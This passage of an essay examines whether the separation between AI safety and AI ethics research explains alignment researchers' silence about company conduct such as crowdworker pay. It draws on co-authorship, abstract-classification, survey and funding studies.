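*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by a group of social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that the leading companies were surprisingly insular, while universities were at the centre of the network. A small group of people with several affiliations, many of whom had moved between universities and industry, connected the rest. Commenters objected that 200 papers was a small sample and that the selection reflected what the community already treats as its canon. Even so, the map makes it harder to blame the field's silence about company conduct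 on a closed circle of company staff and forum users, because the academics at the centre of the network would have had university colleagues who studied labour or inequality.

### What crosses the divide

If the separation kept the criticisms out, they should appear where the two fields meet. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide the best evidence. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints from companies, non-profits and individual researchers. One of them read each title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

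AI safety and AI ethics overlap a good deal. Both study how to explain what models do, how to test them properly, how people misuse them, and how to teach them human preferences. Researchers in both worry about weak governance and opaque training data. But the use of algorithms to manage people at work and the collection of data without consent appear almost entirely in AI ethics. AI ethics also covers labour conditions in much more detail, with a category for the abuse of crowdworkers. AI safety has a category for "AI-assisted coups", which concerns a future seizure of government rather than the power that companies hold now.

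Ethics and safety researchers can ask different questions about the same subject. On both training data and governance, the safety questions are about the model. Ethics researchers who write about training data often ask where it came from, who is accountable for it and whose intellectual property it contains, while safety researchers tend to ask how it affects a model's abilities or what the model has memorised. On governance, ethics researchers are more interested in who is liable when something goes wrong, and safety researchers in whether the system is reliable.

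Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the abstracts of safety papers have become more similar to those of ethics papers over the years, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. A study of abstracts would miss a paragraph on raters' pay in the middle of a paper, and a single reader made all the judgements. But these limits are unlikely to explain the near-absence of whole subjects.

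Roytburg and Miller's keywords for AI ethics included "labor rights" and "digital colonialism", but they published no results by subject. Their proposals for bringing the fields together suggest what work they expect the fields to share. They want joint conference sessions, shared research methods, and tests of whether a model both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats social groups fairly. These tests would not measure how much the model's raters are paid.

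Some people brought the criticisms from AI ethics to AI safety. Raji and Dobbe addressed them to AI safety directly, Mohamed and Isaac worked at a company with its own alignment team, and Kate Crawford commented on the InstructGPT paper. The criticisms still did not spread among alignment researchers, which counts against separation as the main cause.

### What researchers say about working together

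In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 and interviewed 17 researchers from both fields about research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. They found most of these researchers through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the fields together.

Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical or governance researchers, and they valued studying people less than the sociotechnical researchers did. They also rated uncertainty about the methods for studying people as a bigger obstacle, at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers. This uncertainty matters for research on data work, because outsiders usually have to ask labellers what they earn. Bo and colleagues observe that when companies train models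 on human feedback, the person is "a training signal instead of the subject of research".

Several interviewees thought people in the two fields wanted much the same things. A philosopher of AI said that the methods differed but the "mental structure" was the same, and described how hard it was to find the right experts in the other community. This supports the idea that introductions would help. But survey respondents overall rated a lack of collaborators (1.7) as a smaller obstacle than a lack of time (2.6) or funding (2.3). A researcher who met the right sociologist would still need a grant and a supervisor's approval. One student, whose supervisor wanted better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the subjects they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

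The sample probably makes the separation look smaller than it is, because people who attend a conference meant to unite two fields are more open to the other side than most, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. The study also did not cover companies' conduct, so it can't show whether closer contact between the fields would have led anyone to write about it.

### Cause or result

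The two communities also have different funders, which could have produced the separation. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at the joint conference "the safety groups have money and presence". If donors had divided the field, research should follow grants, but *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that compiles public grants, claims that money and attention rarely arrive together. Its most striking example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, which receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But companies do much of that research and pay for it themselves, so a list of grants misses most of the money.

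Company influence may also explain the separation. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes an introduction to the First Monday issue on AI and power, in which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power and wealth of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If so, critics of the companies would have had to publish elsewhere, and the silence about company conduct would have caused the divide between safety and ethics. This is too strong as a general rule, because FAccT, one of the two main AI ethics conferences, belongs to a computing society and publishes work on crowdworkers, even though many ethics researchers have also taken company money.

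The priorities of the two fields probably explain more. If AI safety were defined as all work that aims to prevent harm from AI, it would include most of AI ethics and much of the research on data workers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this definition appealing in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. If people in AI safety define their field more narrowly, they will see labour research as somebody else's job even when they know about it.

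The dates support this order of events. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left privacy, fairness and economics to other researchers in 2016, two years before the two main AI ethics conferences began. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this kind of arrangement, in which one group handles fairness and the other alignment, as "compartmentalized coexistence". The groups can be friendly and still leave some questions that neither studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the arrangement also leads one field to rediscover what the other already knows. AI safety's interest in the concentration of power, which came years after Whittaker's paper, looks partly like a case of this.

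The separation between AI safety and AI ethics may have done more to prolong alignment research's silence about company conduct than to cause it. Students who learn alignment from the field's forums, fellowships and supervisors are likely to encounter the case against AI companies late, and perhaps first as an attack on their own community.
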